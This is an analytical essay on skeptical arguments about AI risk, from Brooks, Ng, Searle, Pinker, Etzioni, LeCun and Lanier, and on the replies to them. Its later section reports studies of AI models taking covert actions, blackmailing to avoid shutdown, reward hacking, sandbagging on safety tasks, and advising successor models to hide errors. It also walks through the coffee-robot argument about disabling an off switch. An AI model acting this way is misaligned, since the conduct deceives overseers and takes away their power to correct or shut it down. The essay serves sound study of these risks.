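Allen and Greaves had written that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil replied by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly, and he thought computing as a whole was also regular even though individual inventors were unpredictable. He also argued that when one technology reached its limits, as vacuum tubes had, researchers were under pressure to find another. This is a reasonable defense of his hardware forecasts, but Allen and Greaves had mainly challenged his forecasts about software.

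His reply about the brain was more relevant. The genome contains the brain's design, which he estimated at only tens of millions of bytes of information. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so it must repeat the same patterns an enormous number of times. He concluded that the brain was far simpler than Allen and Greaves believed.

But a short design isn't necessarily easy to discover. A good encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, yet nobody can guess it. The genome also needs a living cell and years of experience to produce a brain.

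Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, questioned whether people needed to understand the brain at all, since scanning lets them simulate systems they don't understand. Kurzweil noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into the brain. This is the strongest objection to the complexity brake, and the later success of language models supports it, along with the same objection to Chomsky. AI Impacts pointed out that Allen and Greaves described progress as slow and the distance as great but measured neither, so they couldn't show that researchers would fail to reach the singularity by a particular date. Even so, Allen and Greaves expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

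### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In November 2014, less than three weeks after Musk's remark about summoning the demon, he wrote *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. He told readers to relax, because he thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

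Brooks believed the worriers had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress toward a whole mind. A deep learning program could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but it had no concept of "catness" and didn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It couldn't explain how it reached an answer or work out what would follow if the answer were wrong.

Brooks's own robots had similar limits. The Roomba finds its way around rearranged furniture and avoids falling down stairs. When it detects the sound of dirt in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise stops. It seems competent, but it has no concept of people or houses and treats a person like any other obstacle. Giving it broad knowledge of the world, such as Watson appeared to have, would be enormously difficult, and Brooks said nobody was really trying. Researchers had worked for decades on connecting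 a machine's symbols to the things they stand for. Those working on one project, Cyc, had written out millions of facts about everyday life by hand without producing even a simple understanding of the world.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Brooks explained why people overestimate such machines. A person who can describe a photograph as "a baby with a stuffed toy" also knows roughly how babies are built, where this one is in the picture and how to pick it up. So when people see a machine perform well, they assume it has the general competence a human would have. The program that labeled the photograph had none of these other abilities, and a grotesque collage of baby parts could fool it. This is a good reason not to use a few impressive demonstrations to judge how close human-level AI is.

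Brooks also rejected the idea that more computing power would be enough. People had built winged flying machines for over a century, but had only recently made one land on a branch, as birds do. Researchers managed it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling wings. Brooks argued that to succeed, a malevolent AI would need to understand the world, have dexterous hands or other tools, and understand people deeply. He thought each of these was much harder than landing on a branch, and that the work would most likely take centuries.

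In the New York Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) contrasted the agile robots of films with real ones. The article appeared before the finals of a Pentagon robotics contest. The finalists had an hour to do eight tasks, such as driving a car and opening a door, and several fell over.

The bird example is weaker than it looks, because a machine can become powerful without matching everything an animal or a person does. By 1945 no airplane could land on a branch, but airplanes had destroyed whole cities. We therefore can't predict when a machine will become dangerous from a list of the human abilities it lacks. Brooks's account of deep learning also partly undercuts his argument. He noted that many researchers had been sure, wrongly, that its basic algorithm, backpropagation, had no future. New ideas contributed to its success, as he said, but so did faster chips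 and more data.

### Jordan and LeCun on hype

In an October 2014 interview that Brooks cited approvingly, Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, objected to the claim that neural networks work like brains. Real neurons send electrical spikes and have branching dendrites, and the artificial networks had neither. Nobody knew how neurons learn, and Jordan thought scientists were decades or centuries from understanding the brain's deep principles. The introduction to IEEE Spectrum's *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* compared computer vision to physics when Newton sat under his apple tree.

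Jordan was at least as worried about statistics. Companies were drawing conclusions from huge data sets without saying how often those conclusions would be wrong, and he predicted a "big-data winter" when the promises failed. But he disliked how the magazine framed his views. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014), a message to a university mailing list, quoted his correction, in which he denied that big data was a delusion and called it transformative.

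He said little about superintelligence and considered the singularity a topic for philosophers. His remarks are good evidence against expecting a simulated brain soon, but not against other ways of building an intelligent machine.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, had more personal reasons to fear hype, because he had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, including long periods when most researchers ignored them. In 2013 he warned that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, because people made wild claims to impress investors or funders and then couldn't deliver. In a February 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, he said his least favorite description of deep learning was that it works just like the brain.

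LeCun also pointed out in that interview that progress that looks exponential usually meets some limit and levels off. The standard formula for such growth is

growth rate = kx(1 − x/L),

where x is the current level, L is the limit and k is a constant. When x is 1% of L, growth is 99% as fast as it would be without any limit, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. This is a serious problem for anyone who extends a curve to 2045, as Kurzweil did. But it is equally hard to tell from the early part of the curve where the limit is, and it could be far above human intelligence.

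Wladawsky-Berger reported that some experts saw predictions of superintelligence as another round of the hype that had led to the AI winter of the 1980s. The comparison is inexact because Bostrom was not promising a product. The history of hype also gave researchers an incentive to play down dramatic claims of any kind, and it isn't independent evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

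Andrew Ng had started a large deep learning project at Google and by 2015 was chief scientist of Baidu, a Chinese search company. At a conference that March, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might become problems in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but nobody had yet set foot on Mars, and he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away.

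The comparison became popular because it made the worry sound absurd, but it also contains a serious argument. Safety researchers who don't know how a future machine will work may solve the wrong problem. An engineer in 1850 who wanted to make air travel safe could not have designed a useful seat belt or radar system. On this view, even people who accept that superintelligence would be dangerous should wait to work on safety until they know more about how it will work.

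Russell later answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe. Overpopulation would develop gradually after people had settled the planet, but they would need air from the first day. Which comparison is better depends on how suddenly dangerous machines would appear and whether people could correct their first mistakes, which Ng assumed they would have time to do.

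### Replies about uncertainty

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to Brooks in 2015. He praised Brooks's account of current AI and agreed that computing power alone would not produce general intelligence. But he wrote that "nobody's asking whether a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world," and he thought Brooks had confused how bad a risk is with how soon it will come.

Bensinger suspected that Brooks assumed anyone who called for safety research believed human-level AI was imminent, and that anyone who believed this was a follower of Kurzweil. Bostrom did not think it was imminent and did not follow Kurzweil. Others who took the risk seriously also rejected Kurzweil's timetable. When someone shared Allen's article on the forum LessWrong under the title *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, a commenter objected to the words "on schedule" because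 few of the forum's users seemed to believe in a schedule.

Brooks had also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's review of 95 past predictions, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". But in the next paragraph he wrote that, with spectacular luck, people would have AI with the intentions of a lizard in thirty years. Sotala called this a curious thing to say right after admitting that nobody knew. He thought the review was a reason to avoid confidence in either direction.

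If people know only that something will eventually happen and that they have waited t years for it, a crude formula puts the chance that they will wait at least x more years at t/(t + x). By 2014 researchers had pursued human-level AI for 58 years, counting from the 1956 workshop that founded the field. The formula gives a 34% chance that human-level AI would arrive within thirty years and a 22% chance that it would take more than two hundred, both too large to ignore.

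Brooks had a list of abilities that machines lacked and that nobody knew how to build. This was a good reason to think human-level AI wouldn't arrive in the next few years, but it didn't help in choosing between fifty years and three hundred. Bensinger compared the situation to flight. A well-informed person in 1850 had good reason to doubt that airplanes would arrive within sixty years, but no good reason to conclude that they were centuries away. Bensinger admitted that people in 2015 might instead be in the position of someone thinking about flight in 1750.

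### Rutherford and Szilard

In "Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell gave the example of Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933. The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that the time between an expert calling something impossible and someone having the idea that makes it possible is sometimes hours, rather than the centuries Brooks had suggested.

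Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction, but he didn't know which element would sustain one, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark. That is still very fast, but other technologies have taken much longer than experts or officials expected.

| Technology | Early forecast | What happened |
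|---|---|---|
| Atomic power | Rutherford, 1933: moonshine | First reactor in 1942 |
| Airplanes | Wilbur Wright, 1901: not for fifty years | He and his brother flew in 1903 |
| Fusion power | The physicist Homi Bhabha, 1955: a method for controlling fusion within two decades | In 2022 an experiment first released more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but there is still no commercial power plant |
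| HIV vaccine | US health secretary Margaret Heckler, 1984: ready for testing in about two years | Human trials began in 1987, but there is still no approved vaccine |

Fusion is a useful test of Russell's analogy. Physicists knew fusion was possible because it powers the sun, and the United States had exploded a fusion bomb in 1952. But fusion power plants stayed decades away because they required solving a long series of engineering problems. With fission, one unexpected discovery removed the main obstacle. In 2014 nobody knew whether human-level AI needed one missing idea or many, and so whether its development would be more like that of fission or fusion power.

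Russell acknowledged that the Rutherford story didn't prove AI would be dangerous. It shows that an expert's dismissal is weak evidence that something is centuries away, but it isn't evidence that the thing is close. People who quote Rutherford tend to forget the experts whose optimistic predictions were wrong.

### The middle position of Dietterich and Horvitz

Some skeptics about timing still wanted researchers to study the danger. In early 2014 Horvitz proposed that Stanford University host a hundred-year study of AI's effects, with a new report every five years. His memo on its purpose, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), listed the loss of control among the topics. He wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", because research could show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or help to prevent them. But he thought delays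 in putting useful AI to work, for example in hospitals, would probably remain a bigger problem, and he worried that fear might slow or stop important research.

Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, and Horvitz developed this position in "Rise of Concerns about AI", an October 2015 article for computer scientists. They doubted that a machine could suddenly improve itself without limit, because many problems in learning and reasoning get harder very quickly as they grow. For example, if a game offers 30 possible moves each turn, a program that checks every possibility needs 900 times as much computing power to look two moves further ahead. This is a good reason to doubt that more speed always brings much more intelligence, but it doesn't set a limit near the human level. Programs can take shortcuts, and chess programs had passed the best human players despite this obstacle.

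They still wanted computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of machines, even if the risk was very small and far in the future. But they thought nearer problems deserved more effort, including software errors, cyberattacks and systems that take instructions too literally. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible should not drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger pedestrians.

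The airport example is a small version of Russell's problem of badly specified objectives, and it weakens Ng's claim that nobody could work on the danger productively. Researchers could study how to make a car act on what its passenger meant without knowing when superintelligence would arrive or how it would work. This research would be a start, though it might not be enough for a far more capable machine, which could find ways around its designers' corrections.

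Their article didn't end the skepticism. Markoff (2016) reported that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. Horvitz later gave the long term more weight. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), he and three other researchers, two of whom had served on the 2009 panel, called both the short-term and long-term effects of AI critically important.

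## Searle and Pinker: machines have no motives

John Searle, Steven Pinker and Oren Etzioni argued that a machine would need a motive to turn on people, and that intelligence doesn't supply one. This objection would apply even if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, whereas many of the skeptics about timing accepted that a dangerous machine might arrive one day. Searle thought computers have no motives because they aren't conscious. Pinker thought people's desire to dominate came from evolution, so an engineered machine needn't share it. Etzioni thought a program only does the tasks people give it, however intelligent it is.

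### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, had argued since 1980 that a computer can't understand anything just by running a program. In Scientific American (1990) he restated his best-known argument, the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a book of rules for matching them by shape. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program also just manipulates symbols by rule, so it doesn't understand them either.

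He applied this to Bostrom's book in his review "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 9, 2014). In passages quoted in computer scientist Bill Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), Searle accepted that a computer without consciousness could fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess. But he argued that fearing "a maliciously motivated superintelligence" meant supposing that the malice was real, and that real malice required consciousness. He concluded that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves".

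Searle thought it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight. He also thought people might someday build a machine that duplicates what the brain does, including consciousness. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his comparison with an artificial heart, which pumps blood, unlike a computer model of a heart.

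Searle's review relied on a distinction between things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mountains, and things that exist only because people treat them in a certain way, such as money. Searle put the information in computers in the second group. He had reviewed Luciano Floridi's book along with Bostrom's, and when Floridi complained, Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that all information depends on conscious minds. On this view, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess.

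Hibbard answered that Searle had it backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does. A computer that ran the world economy could do great harm without malice. Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that Bostrom had left open in his book whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In a note that mentioned Searle, Bostrom added that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Searle mentioned neither passage in his review.

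Bensinger asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would care which moves Deep Blue made and how good those moves were, not whether it counted as a chess player. Similarly, people can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious. Bensinger thought consciousness would matter instead for how people ought to treat the machine.

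Searle's own Chinese Room makes his conclusion hard to defend. In it, a book of rules produces perfect conversation without any understanding. If that is possible, another book of rules might produce excellent plans without any real motive, and someone could carry out those plans. Searle could have replied that good planning requires consciousness. Bensinger admitted that nobody could rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness evolved to do. But then Searle would be arguing that an unconscious superintelligence is impossible, not that it would be harmless.

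### Knight Capital

Bensinger's example of harm without malice was Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in American stocks. On August 1, 2012, the firm started using new trading software. Over the next 45 minutes, its computers made millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost $440 million before tax.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, later found that a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server began running an old routine that should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Because of an earlier change to the software, the routine no longer registered that its orders had gone through, so it kept sending more.

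Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, used the same case against the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had said that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. The Knight Capital case is a good answer to Searle, because the code had no malice, real or simulated, and nearly bankrupted the firm anyway. But the code didn't plan anything or resist when people shut it down. Bostrom's catastrophe also requires a machine that can foresee an attempt to stop it, and Pinker denied that such a machine would have any reason to interfere.

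### Pinker on intelligence and dominance

Pinker's view of the mind was almost the opposite of Searle's. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, described beliefs as a kind of information, thinking as a kind of computation and motivation as a kind of feedback and control. He accepted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, although he doubted that anyone would have enough economic reason to build one. So he couldn't say that machines are incapable of having motives. His argument, which he had first given in November 2014 in a comment on Jaron Lanier's essay "The Myth of AI", was about where motives come from:

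1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal.
2. The goal is separate from that ability. In his words, "being smart is not the same as wanting something".
3. People seek power because natural selection, which is a competition, shaped their brains.
4. Engineers will design AI, so it need not seek power.

Pinker accused people who feared AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that they never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

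The first two steps are Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Muehlhauser wrote that he was glad Pinker agreed with it. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), a conversation with Russell, Pinker acknowledged the overlap and called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy way" of referring to the philosopher David Hume's distinction between reason and goals.

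Pinker rejected the next step, instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different goals would seek the same means. Muehlhauser relied on it in his reply to Pinker's 2014 comment. He agreed that expecting a machine to behave like a despot would be anthropomorphism. But he argued that even a machine that only calculated digits of pi, with no urge to dominate, would have reason to take resources and to remove people who could interrupt it by, for example, building nuclear bombs or rival AIs.

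Bensinger argued that Pinker should have asked how often wild animals treat us as friends, rather than how common aggression is among people. He wrote that animals mostly treat us as obstacles or food, and that nature is violent "not because it is male but because it is inhuman". This doesn't answer Pinker's third step, since natural selection shaped wild animals too.

Pinker addressed the survival argument directly in 2020 and gave two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. These examples refute the idea that every complex system protects itself. But a phone doesn't plan, so it can't use survival as a means to anything. The bee gives up its life when that helps the colony, much as Bostrom's machine would if that served its goal better.

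### Safeguards and common sense

Pinker's better argument, made in 2015, was that roboticists would build in safeguards as they went along. He called it "bizarre" to think otherwise, and said they would need only the common sense that went into designing food processors and table saws. He expected progress to be slow enough for people to learn from each version.

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker called the stories about literal-minded machines self-refuting because they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. They also assume a machine that can rewire human brains but can't work out what its makers meant. He argued that intelligence includes the ability to choose actions that balance conflicting goals and to understand what a speaker intends.

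He cited past safety improvements to support his confidence in engineers. Deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve designs. This is evidence that safety improves along with technology. But the method relies on accidents that have already happened, so it works only while each mistake leaves people able to correct the next design.

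Pinker's point about the foolish machine conflates understanding an intention with acting on it. A tax lawyer may understand what a legislature meant and still advise a client to use a loophole. Bostrom was worried about a machine that would likewise understand what its makers intended but not act on it.

### Etzioni's calculator

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, replied to Musk and Hawking in a December 2014 essay. According to the extracts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he thought the fear of AI rested on a single mistake, which was that it "equates intelligence with autonomy". He compared an AI that pursues its own purposes to a calculator that decides what to calculate.

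In a 2017 lecture, Etzioni called AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go, "a fancy calculator" that didn't even know it had won. He thought people confuse intelligence with autonomy because they know intelligence best from other people, who have both.

Etzioni was right that a machine can be intelligent without being autonomous, and AlphaGo is a good example. But the machines that Omohundro and Russell described don't choose their own purposes either. They cause harm while carrying out a task that somebody gave them. Engineers can also add autonomy, for example by connecting a calculator to a program that decides which calculation to do next, and customers may well pay for it.

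Etzioni had worked on this problem himself. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld wrote "The First Law of Robotics", which a user of the forum LessWrong described as one of the most widely read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety. The paper describes a program with no purposes of its own that is told to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

The 2014 essay also warned that unjustified fear could delay technology that would save lives. Russell, in his conversation with Pinker, called this kind of argument ridiculous. He said that a nuclear engineer who worries about a meltdown is not against electricity. He added that the Chernobyl accident had devastated the nuclear industry, so people lost the benefits of nuclear power because they had paid too little attention to its risks.

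### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". The article started an argument on Facebook, which a reader saved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. This time the skeptics had to respond directly to the argument that a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal, because Russell presented it as mathematics.

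He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off before it does so, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The plan with the highest expected reward then includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred and no survival instinct.

Zador asked why anyone should accept that this plan was the best one, since people would retaliate. LeCun said that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to put safeguards in the objective. A small calculation makes it easier to see where they differed. Let coffee be worth 1, let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off, and let q be the chance that pressing the button leads other people to stop it. Let c be a penalty that the designers attach to pressing. Then

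value of leaving the person alone = 1 − p

value of pressing the button = 1 − q − c

and the robot presses only if p is greater than q + c. Russell's example sets q and c at zero, so any risk of being switched off is enough. If p is 1% and q is 5%, the robot leaves the person alone even without a penalty.

Zador in effect argued that q is large in the real world, and LeCun that c, the penalty, would be large. But q falls as a machine becomes more powerful compared with the people around it, and the penalty covers only what the designers thought of, so a robot that locks the kitchen door incurs no penalty. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to prevent.

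LeCun also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. If something went wrong, people could change its objective far more easily than they can change each other. The machine would also be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. If all else failed, he added, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources. He assumed throughout that people would notice the problem while they could still correct it.

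LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in its app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell answered that it had stopped because those were the wrong objectives, and that competent people had given them to a system connected to billions of users. LeCun thought this was unremarkable, since the company had seen bad side effects and taken measures against them. Both had a point, because skilled engineers do choose bad objectives for powerful systems, and they can replace them as long as they control the system and want to.

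Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk to humanity. LeCun eventually said, more precisely, that he and Russell disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten everyone. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* later found that nobody had significantly changed their mind, and argued that the two sides should have debated how probable power-seeking is.

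### Pinker and Russell in 2020

When Pinker talked to Russell the following year, he conceded that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace. But he called such a system self-evidently unintelligent and doubted that anyone would put it in charge of anything. Even a car, he argued, has brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler as well as an engine.

Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine with a thousand goals still has to weigh them against each other, which produces a single ranking of possible futures, so anything the designers leave out is still at risk. He said that nobody puts the color of the sky on a list of human values, but a lot of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

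Pinker's remedy was to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control. Russell pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic fault. Testing a machine that acts in the world would be much harder, because the testers would also have to simulate the world.

Pinker used this point against him, arguing that if the world is too complicated for people to foresee how a machine will fail, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee everything people will do. The machine would have to learn by experiment, no faster than events unfold. This is a strong argument against the idea that a machine would be all-powerful as soon as someone switched it on, but a machine could be far from all-powerful and still plan better than its operators.

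Russell's and Pinker's forecasts were closer than their argument suggests. Russell didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings and thought people would probably act on them. For that reason, he thought people needed to discuss how such systems could fail. Pinker thought the discussion was using up a "worry budget" that people should spend on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

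### Tests on trained systems

LeCun had also said in 2019 that essentially no existing AI system was autonomous. After developers trained a system to meet an objective, it carried out its task without regard to that objective. Language models changed this, because people can give an already trained model a new goal in plain words, along with the tools to pursue it. By 2025 researchers could therefore test what such systems do when honesty or obedience gets in the way of a goal.

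OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) described tests that the company ran with Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. The researchers measured how often models took "covert actions", deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to their task. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the evaluation had 26 setups and more than 180 environments. The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such behavior before acting, and measured the rate again.

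A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, covered in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026), tested how AI models react to being switched off. In the simulations, a model receives information that its operators are about to shut it down and could try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Chloe Li and her colleagues trained two models from the Chinese Qwen family on documents that explained the reasons for the models' intended values, and then on examples of good behavior.

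| Model | What researchers counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | Covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B (The Decoder) | Harmful acts when facing shutdown | 54% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (The Decoder) | Harmful acts when facing shutdown | 68% | 5% |

The researchers built these situations to bring out bad behavior, so the rates don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI said it had no evidence that models then in use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. The improvements are also uncertain, because some of the training may have taught the models how to behave in tests. The OpenAI models often reasoned that they were probably in a test, and when researchers removed that reasoning, covert actions increased.

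It is also unclear where the motives came from. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5, a later model, sometimes broke promises or falsified measurements, and that the goals in its instructions strongly affected how often it deceived people. In those cases people supplied the goal and the model found the means, as in Russell's coffee example. Models may also imitate the people whose writing they learned from, including novelists who wrote about machines that fight for their lives. If so, Pinker's third step has a gap, because natural selection shaped those people even though it didn't shape the machines.

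Several findings from late 2026 concern behavior that nobody asked for. The security firm Irregular told GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, not to output code it had memorized. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a system gets the result a test measures while defeating the test's purpose. A simpler explanation might be that the model can't reliably distinguish memorized code from new code.

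Such results were common by then. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) cited a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. American models did similar things. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* (2026) described an OpenAI agent that was supposed to find information online but instead created its own source to cite.

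A finding about GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, comes closer to Omohundro's theory. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (2026) reported that during training the model began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. Omohundro had predicted that a capable system would try to keep its goals, and advising a successor is one way to do that. But advice to hide errors and unsafe behavior doesn't show that the model had a lasting goal to protect.

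OpenAI researchers and outside critics disagreed about what such behavior means. In November 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quoted an OpenAI experiment on matched programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the grading criteria on tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on tasks presented as work on making AI more capable. Marcus Williams of OpenAI saw no evidence that this was strategic. He suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the result "terrifying if true".

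Williams was similarly cautious about a model that, while working as a researcher's assistant, read that its instance might be shut down for an upgrade. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the model considered arranging to restart itself, decided against it, and told the researcher about the coming interruption. Williams didn't count this as misalignment, meaning a conflict between the model's goals and its developers' intentions, but thought such reasoning could make other incidents worse.

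Searle would say that all these models only behave as if they had goals. He may be right, but that would not change the measured rates of misbehavior or any damage that resulted. Pinker's central claim has held up much better, since none of these studies found that a desire to dominate comes with intelligence. How often the models misbehaved depended heavily on their training and instructions, as one would expect if goals are separate from intelligence. This is also a reason for hope, because it means developers can change the behavior.

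Pinker's confidence that common sense would be enough looks weaker. OpenAI's o3 withheld or distorted information in 13% of tests, which OpenAI had not intended. After training the model specifically not to do this, OpenAI still found rare but serious failures. In November 2026, UA.News reported that Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI to investigate whether its models try to undermine their own alignment.

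## Lanier and others: the fear is a myth that hides present problems

Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, thought that arguing about what a machine would do, as Searle, Pinker and Etzioni did, was itself harmful. He said people who hoped for superhuman machines and people who feared them believed the same myth, which kept both from noticing how companies were already using computers. The writer Cory Doctorow, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the web developer Maciej Cegłowski made related criticisms for different reasons.

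### The Edge discussion

In November 2014 Lanier visited John Brockman, who ran Edge, and talked for an hour without interruption about news reports on Musk and Hawking. Brockman published the talk on November 14 as "The Myth Of AI" and invited comments of up to 500 words. Eighteen people contributed, including Pinker, Russell and Rodney Brooks.

Not everyone sided with Lanier. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, agreed with Bostrom that the perils were as real as the benefits. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that those worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom's book made that argument.

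Lanier had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought to get into pattern recognition, and he called the field wonderful. According to the blog Utopia or Dystopia, he told Vanity Fair that autumn that humanlike machines were likely by about 2100. By "myth" he meant the story that programs such as face recognition are early steps toward a new form of life that will surpass people and take over.

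### What Lanier thought the myth did

The first harm on Lanier's list was the AI winter, which he blamed on exaggerated promises. He said this complaint was not unusual, and many AI researchers shared it.

His second complaint was about programs that recommend films, books or romantic partners. He thought people accept the recommendations because they think of the program as intelligent and have nothing to compare its advice with. His example was Netflix, where he said recommendations distracted customers from how few films it then had to stream.

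He also argued that such a program can't easily distinguish what people like from what it has led them to choose. Suppose 100 people like two films equally, but 70 of them watch whichever film the service lists first, while the other 30 split evenly. The first film gets 85 viewers and the second gets 15, so the service ranks the first as far more popular and keeps listing it first. A company could test for this effect by showing a random group no recommendations, but Lanier thought most people's choices already reflected years of using such systems. He expected this to lead to "mass incompetence" rather than a machine like Skynet.

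Lanier was most concerned about pay. For about thirty years, researchers had tried to write a compact program that could translate using dictionaries and rules. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by matching phrases against a huge collection of human translations. Because language changes every day, companies that offered translation services had to keep collecting new examples from millions of translators, who didn't know about it and weren't paid. Meanwhile, translators' incomes were falling. Lanier pointed out that the services still needed translators, whereas the car had made buggy-whip makers unnecessary.

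People usually answer that translators benefit from free services too. Lanier replied that free services don't help someone who is too sick to work, whereas wages, savings and property do. He compared the situation to building pyramids for a god when it is the priests who benefit. In his view, describing a service as an intelligent being hides the people whose work it uses.

These complaints are serious, and the one about unpaid work applies even more clearly to language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people. But fear of superintelligence isn't the main cause of any of these problems. Apple used Siri's name and voice to sell phones, and a company can underpay translators whether or not anyone worries about extinction. Bostrom's argument also doesn't depend on where a machine's abilities come from, because a machine that had learned everything from unpaid translators could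 still pursue a badly chosen goal.

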